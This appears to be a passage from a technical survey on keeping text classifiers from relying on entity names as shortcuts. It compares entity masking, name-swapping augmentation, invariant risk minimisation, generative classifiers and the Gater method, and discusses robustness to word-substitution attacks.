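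Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure what the classifier relied on. In SST-2 sentences that TextFooler had altered, they removed one word at a time by setting its embedding to zero and recorded the change in the label's probability. They added up the normalised changes for words that people had judged to have the same sentiment as the sentence. The total was −7.9% for ordinary BERT and 4.6% with the bottleneck. For a selected group of 200 sentences, the totals were −3.6% and 23.7%.

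A higher total could mean that the bottleneck directs the classifier towards opinion words, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. But the score also tends to rise when a classifier gets more sentences right, and in the selected group the bottleneck classifier was 92.0% accurate and ordinary BERT 7.3%. Comparing the two on unaltered sentences that both classify correctly would separate reliance on opinion words from accuracy. The measure also leaves out names, so it can't show whether their influence grew or shrank.

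### Entities chosen in advance

Researchers can choose what to hide themselves, which avoids using a selector that learns shortcuts. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*. Their classifier assigns medical articles to publication types such as randomised trials or case reports. The label depends on the study's design, but diseases and drugs can serve as shortcuts because some designs are more common in some fields.

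Ming and colleagues chose six kinds of entity that should not affect the label: chemicals, anatomy, disorders, genes, places and physiology. They used software with a medical vocabulary to find these entities. In half of the 116,368 training articles, they replaced each entity with a marker for its kind, so that a drug's name became "chemical".

They also tried domain-adversarial training, which leaves the text visible but is meant to remove topic information from the classifier's internal representation. A second classifier learns to predict 53 subject terms, such as "Cardiovascular Diseases", from that representation. Its training signal reaches the shared network with the sign reversed, so its updates there make the topic harder to predict. Despite its name, the method involves no attack on the input.

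Ming and colleagues tested the classifiers' reliance on entities by replacing each entity in the test articles with a different one of the same kind and adding random word edits. The table gives each classifier's micro-averaged F1 scores and the share of correct labels it lost.

| Training | Clean text | Entities replaced | Correct labels lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
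| Entity masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Entity masking reduced the damage by about a fifth without lowering clean performance. For randomised trials in people, it reduced the fall in F1 from 0.192 to 0.101. Domain-adversarial training had almost no effect on this measure. The paper illustrates its benefit with an article in which the method shifted the classifier's attention to "prospective" and "randomized" and corrected a mistake, but this example was probably not typical, given the overall figures.

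Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring reliance on entity names, but its random edits and awkward replacements also damaged the text. In one example, "colorectal cancer" became "Malignant neoplasm of dome urinary IV". Some labels were therefore lost because of the damaged text rather than reliance on entity names, although every classifier faced the same test.

Masking entities in all the training articles instead of half lowered the score to 0.661 on clean text and 0.591 after replacement, probably because the test text then contained actual drug names and the training text did not. Masking entities at test time too would remove that mismatch.

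People and a fixed vocabulary determine what to hide, so the selection can't shift towards whatever predicts the label. It can still miss things, such as the journal's name, which is included in this study's inputs and could predict the type of article but doesn't belong to any of the six kinds. The markers also reveal the category of each hidden entity, so separate markers for cities and countries would fully preserve the shortcut in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

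### Robustness to attack and reliance on names

The methods differ in who or what chooses the hidden words, and their tests differ in whether they measure robustness, reliance or neither.

| Method | What chooses the hidden words | Can the choice follow a shortcut? | Accuracy under attack | Reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RanMASK, CERT-ED | Chance | No | Large gains | Limited by the vote, but not measured |
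| DDM | Rarity in the training data | No | Large gains | Not measured |
| Token masking | Chance | No | Not tested | Not measured |
| MASKER | Attention of an ordinary classifier | Yes, by design | Not tested | Examples only |
| Rationale models | Selector trained on the labels | Yes | Gains and losses | Measured for inserted sentences |
| Bottleneck after BERT | Compression trained on the labels | Yes | Large gains | Measured for opinion words under attack |
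| Entity masking | Researchers | No, but they can miss one | Not tested with a search attack | Reduced for medical entities |

None of these results shows whether hiding names would undo an effect of substitution training. One could test this on film reviews by replacing every person's name with the same marker during both training and testing. The classifier could then learn nothing specific to Halvorsen, and clean accuracy should fall only by the amount that directors' reputations had contributed. ENDEF, by contrast, masked names only at random and only during training.

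If substitution training increases reliance on directors' names, hiding those names should improve accuracy on reviews with reversed reputations more for an adversarially trained classifier than for an ordinary one. The benefit could be limited because film titles, character names and numerical ratings may also predict the label, and a classifier trained without directors' names could learn to rely on these instead.

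## Remedies that leave the whole input visible

Training can also keep a classifier from relying on a director's name without removing the name from the input. The simplest way to do this is to let the attack change names too.

### Letting the attack change names

Suppose the substitution set for Halvorsen's name contains the names of other directors, including Okafor, an invented director whose films mostly get bad reviews. During training, the review can then become "Okafor has made a perfect thriller" and keep its positive label.

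In the theory section's worked example, the opinion word agrees with the label in 90% of reviews and the director's name in 80%. A rule that follows the name has 80% robust accuracy if the attacker can't change the name. If the attacker can always swap in a director with the opposite reputation, the rule's robust accuracy falls to zero, and the opinion word is again the better cue. Random swaps have a weaker effect because if the trainer replaces half of the names with random ones that agree with the label half the time, the name still agrees in 65% of reviews. The best weight on the name then falls from 1.39 to 0.62, but not to zero.

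A classifier then does better by relying on cues the attack still can't change. If the film's title agrees with the label in 75% of reviews, the title is a more accurate cue than the opinion word once the attacker can reverse that word in more than a sixth of reviews. The trainer therefore also has to find the other cues the attack doesn't cover, although a language model can propose candidates, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's method.

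The choice of replacements matters too. The original PWWS attack offers only one candidate for each class and type of name, a rule that *Semantic Stealth* (2024) also describes. A classifier could learn to ignore that one name and keep relying on other names. *Breaking BERT* (2021), which attacks software that recognises names, draws 50 random candidates of the same type and discards those that change the sentence too much.

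### When the label survives a swap

Name swaps are safe only if the original label is still correct afterwards. That holds for directors in film reviews, but not for every task. If a British newspaper sorts its articles into domestic and foreign news, changing "France" to "Britain" in a report on an election changes the correct label. Training on that swap with the original label would teach the classifier to ignore a core feature.

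Replacing a name with another of the same type can still produce nonsense. *Entity-to-Text based Data Augmentation for various Named Entity Recognition Tasks* (2022) gives the example of "EU's German wing" becoming "EU's World War Two wing", because both names belong to a "miscellaneous" type. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) avoids this by swapping only the names of people and organisations. These swaps generally preserve what matters for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things named in a sentence are related.

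Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied how a toxic-comment classifier's scores change when one identity term is swapped for another, such as "gay" for "straight". They compared three remedies on convolutional networks: replacing every identity term with the same marker, adding swapped copies to the training data, and penalising differences in score between a comment and its swapped copy. The table shows how much a swap changed the predicted probability of "toxic" for non-toxic comments.

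| Training | 35 terms used in training | 12 held-out terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 14.0 points | 9.1 points |
| One marker for all terms | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Swapped copies | 12.7 | 8.7 |
| Penalty (strongest setting) | 0.2 | 7.6 |

Adding swapped copies helped little even with the terms the copies covered, and no method helped much with new terms. A trainer who swaps directors' names may therefore need to cover every name that matters, although training on thousands of names could generalise better than training on 35 terms.

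At its strongest setting, the penalty also made the network miss 83 toxic comments that the ordinary network had caught. One researcher judged that swapping the identity term could change the correct label for 27 of them. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments didn't solve the problem, because the network learned nearly identical embeddings for the identity terms and so treated them alike in toxic comments too.

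### Trials of name replacement

Trainers can also replace names when the classifier is in use. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven language models for the sentiment towards each politician. They had excluded sentences where a swap would mislead, such as those containing "US President Donald Trump". Every model's answers varied with the name in all six languages tested. Replacing the real names with invented ones, matched for gender, birth year and country, made the answers more consistent and usually slightly more accurate. Some differences remained, with female names getting slightly more positive answers than male ones.

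*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a model that marks private information in text. Swapping organisation names half the time during training did not help, and the final version keeps the original names. This result may not apply to review classifiers, which can ignore names, because a tagger has to find them.

*READ* (Li, Hogan and Shang, 2024), a study of relation extraction, comes nearest to combining coverage of names with substitution attacks. Li and colleagues first attacked existing models with TextFooler. On one dataset, names made up 17% of the words but 36% of the words the attack changed, which suggests that the models relied heavily on names. Their adversarial training shifts embeddings instead of replacing words. It leaves a random 10% to 15% of the non-name words unshifted, so that more of the fixed attack budget falls on names.

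| Dataset | TextFooler: ordinary | TextFooler: READ | BAE: ordinary | BAE: READ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemEval | 15.9% | 18.8% | 30.5% | 32.5% |
| ReTACRED | 27.6% | 38.9% | 41.4% | 49.6% |
| Wiki80 | 8.5% | 10.7% | 37.8% | 40.0% |

Accuracy under attack rose on all three datasets, and performance on clean text rose slightly. The models' reliance on names changed much less. On Wiki80, names made up 35.4% of the words TextFooler changed, down from 36.4%. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with training on word substitutions that leave names alone, so the study doesn't show whether covering names undoes an effect of such training.

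### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires no list of names. Instead, it requires training data from several environments, such as different years, in which the shortcut's link to the label differs. Suppose that directors' names agree with the label in 90% of reviews in one period and 70% in another, while the opinion words stay equally reliable. The best weight for the names then differs between the periods, and IRM penalises rules that depend on them:

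$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here Φ produces the classifier's scores, R^e is the average loss in environment e, and w multiplies all the scores. If scaling the scores up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero, which adds a penalty to the training loss. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

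A classifier that uses only the names would give them a weight of 1.39, the best value for the two periods combined. Its gradients would be −0.139 in one period and +0.139 in the other, so with λ = 100 the penalty is about 3.8. Using the names reduces the total loss by only about 0.39, so ignoring them is better. The opinion word, with a weight of 2.20, incurs no penalty in either period.

This calculation assumes that every review contains such a name. If only 1% do, the benefit falls by a factor of 100, but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000 because it is squared. The classifier would then keep using the names. The gradient also sums over all the names, so the contributions from a director whose reputation improves and one whose reputation declines can cancel out. IRM may therefore work less well on thousands of rare names than on one common shortcut.

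In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three datasets with three kinds of shortcut. They inserted a word that usually matched the label, inserted a word linked to a hidden factor that also influenced the label, or selected texts so that an existing property, such as length, matched the label. They trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed DistilBERT model. The table compares accuracy under ordinary training and under IRM.

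| Shortcut | Dataset | Same distribution | Shortcut reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word matching the label | Book reviews (helpfulness) | 81.4% → 75.8% | 11.7% → 67.2% |
| | News topics | 81.0% → 76.9% | 41.7% → 79.8% |
| | Film genres | 81.2% → 79.0% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Word linked to a hidden factor | Book reviews (helpfulness) | 86.9% → 83.3% | 50.1% → 63.8% |
| | News topics | 86.2% → 74.5% | 24.4% → 69.9% |
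| | Film genres | 74.0% → 71.8% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selected texts | Book reviews (helpfulness) | 84.3% → 78.8% | 54.4% → 72.1% |
| | News topics | 92.6% → 88.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% |
| | Film genres | 79.4% → 71.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM improved accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed, and reduced it by 2.2 to 11.7 points when the shortcut still held. The experiment was favourable to IRM because the environments differed in exactly the shortcut that later reversed. Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier work on sentence pairs found little benefit when the environments were different genres of text. For names, the years of the Weibo posts used to test ENDEF would be more promising environments, since the link between names and fake news changed over that period.

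They also added actors' names to 5% of film reviews. In one environment, Morgan Freeman's name always appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. In the other, this pattern held 85% of the time. With ordinary training, putting the misleading name in the test reviews lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With IRM at λ = 100, accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%.

That average combines different effects for the two names. After IRM, putting Freeman's name in negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, compared with 22.1 after ordinary training. Putting Sandler's name in positive reviews raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so IRM had reversed the effect of his name instead of removing it. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, kept overall accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training but reduced the average drop from the inserted names only from 18.6 to 14.6 points.

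### Generative classifiers

The generative classifiers mentioned earlier learn how probable the whole text is under each label, and then pick the label that makes the text most probable. For a language model that predicts one token at a time, the score for label y is

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)$$

where x_i is the i-th token and x_{<i} is the text before it. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, a special token for the label stands at the start of each text. To classify a review, the model reads it once with the positive token and once with the negative one.

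An ordinary classifier that already predicts "positive" confidently from Halvorsen's name has little left to learn from the review. A generative classifier still has to learn how probable "perfect" and "thriller" are, but it may also use the name. If it learned the exact frequencies in the worked example, it would give the word a weight of 2.20 and the name a weight of 1.39, just as an ideal ordinary classifier would. Any advantage it has must come from what it learns from limited data.

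The December 2025 results include only one text benchmark, CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Each of its groups combines a toxicity label with a mention of a particular demographic group. The table compares three ways of training the same transformer from scratch.

| What the model learns | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
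| Label given the text, plus the text itself | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Text given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The second row suggests that the model has to learn to predict text separately for each label. The improvement on the worst group was smaller over another ordinary transformer (53.3%) and over the best method designed to counter shortcuts (58.1%). Overall accuracy was more than ten points lower than with any of these alternatives, which is a serious drawback for a system that mostly handles ordinary comments.

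Results were more favourable to generative classifiers on the four image benchmarks, which include the only three where these classifiers were also the most accurate on ordinary test data. But after the shift, their lead on one of the four was only half a point. The image classifiers used a different kind of generative model, so their results provide little evidence about film reviews.

A simulation in the same paper shows when the approach can fail. The generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut when the core feature varied little within each class. When the core feature was four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary method on both ordinary and shifted data. Film reviewers express opinions in many different ways, so the second case may be the more relevant one.

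### Noise against sentiment attached to names

Pretrained models can associate a name with positive or negative sentiment before they see any labelled reviews. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Sentiment Classification via Adaptive Gumbel Attack* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called Gater to counter this. Gater perturbs the model's representation of the text instead of changing words, because altering a name can drastically change its meaning.

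Gater hides the context around entities and passes the resulting representation to pairs of small networks. One network in each pair learns to keep the sentiment attached to the entities, while the other learns to remove it using random noise. The difference between their outputs is the estimated bias, which Gater subtracts from the representation of the full text during training. It adds more pairs, up to seven, while the classifier's confidence remains low, and discards all of them before testing.

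Tian and colleagues cite the Gumbel-Max trick to argue that the noise preserves meaning. But the trick is about drawing random samples from a set of categories, so it doesn't guarantee that a perturbed representation keeps its meaning.

They tested Gater with four pretrained models on seven datasets. It never lowered accuracy, but in 25 of the 28 combinations it raised accuracy by half a point or less. The largest gain, from 84.1% to 86.1%, was for BERT on a dataset of opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. To measure reliance on names, they took 400 entities per dataset, appended each one to reviews ten times, and recorded how far the predicted sentiment moved. It moved less with Gater. However, repeating a name ten times is very different from mentioning a director once, and none of the tests reversed an association learned from the training labels. Gater might remove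 the sentiment that BERT already attached to "Apple" without preventing a classifier from learning Halvorsen's reputation.

### Requirements and missing tests

The four remedies require different knowledge in advance, and only name replacement has come close to a joint test with substitution attacks.

| Remedy | What the trainer needs in advance | Tested with word substitution attacks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
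| Name replacement | The names to cover, and a rule for when the label survives | Partly: Li and colleagues shifted names' embeddings and tested under TextFooler and BAE |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environments in which the shortcut's link to the label differs | No |
| Generative classifier | Nothing about the shortcut | No |
| Gater | A way to find entities in the text | No |

A remedy that works when tested separately may still fail when combined with substitution training. With IRM, for example, the attack itself could make opinion words look unstable. Suppose that the attacker can reverse the opinion word in 10% of reviews in one environment and 30% in another, perhaps because the reviews differ in length. Under attack, the word then agrees with the label in 81% of reviews in the first environment and 63% in the second. IRM would penalise the classifier for using the word, and the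 classifier could again favour a director's name that predicts the label more consistently across environments.
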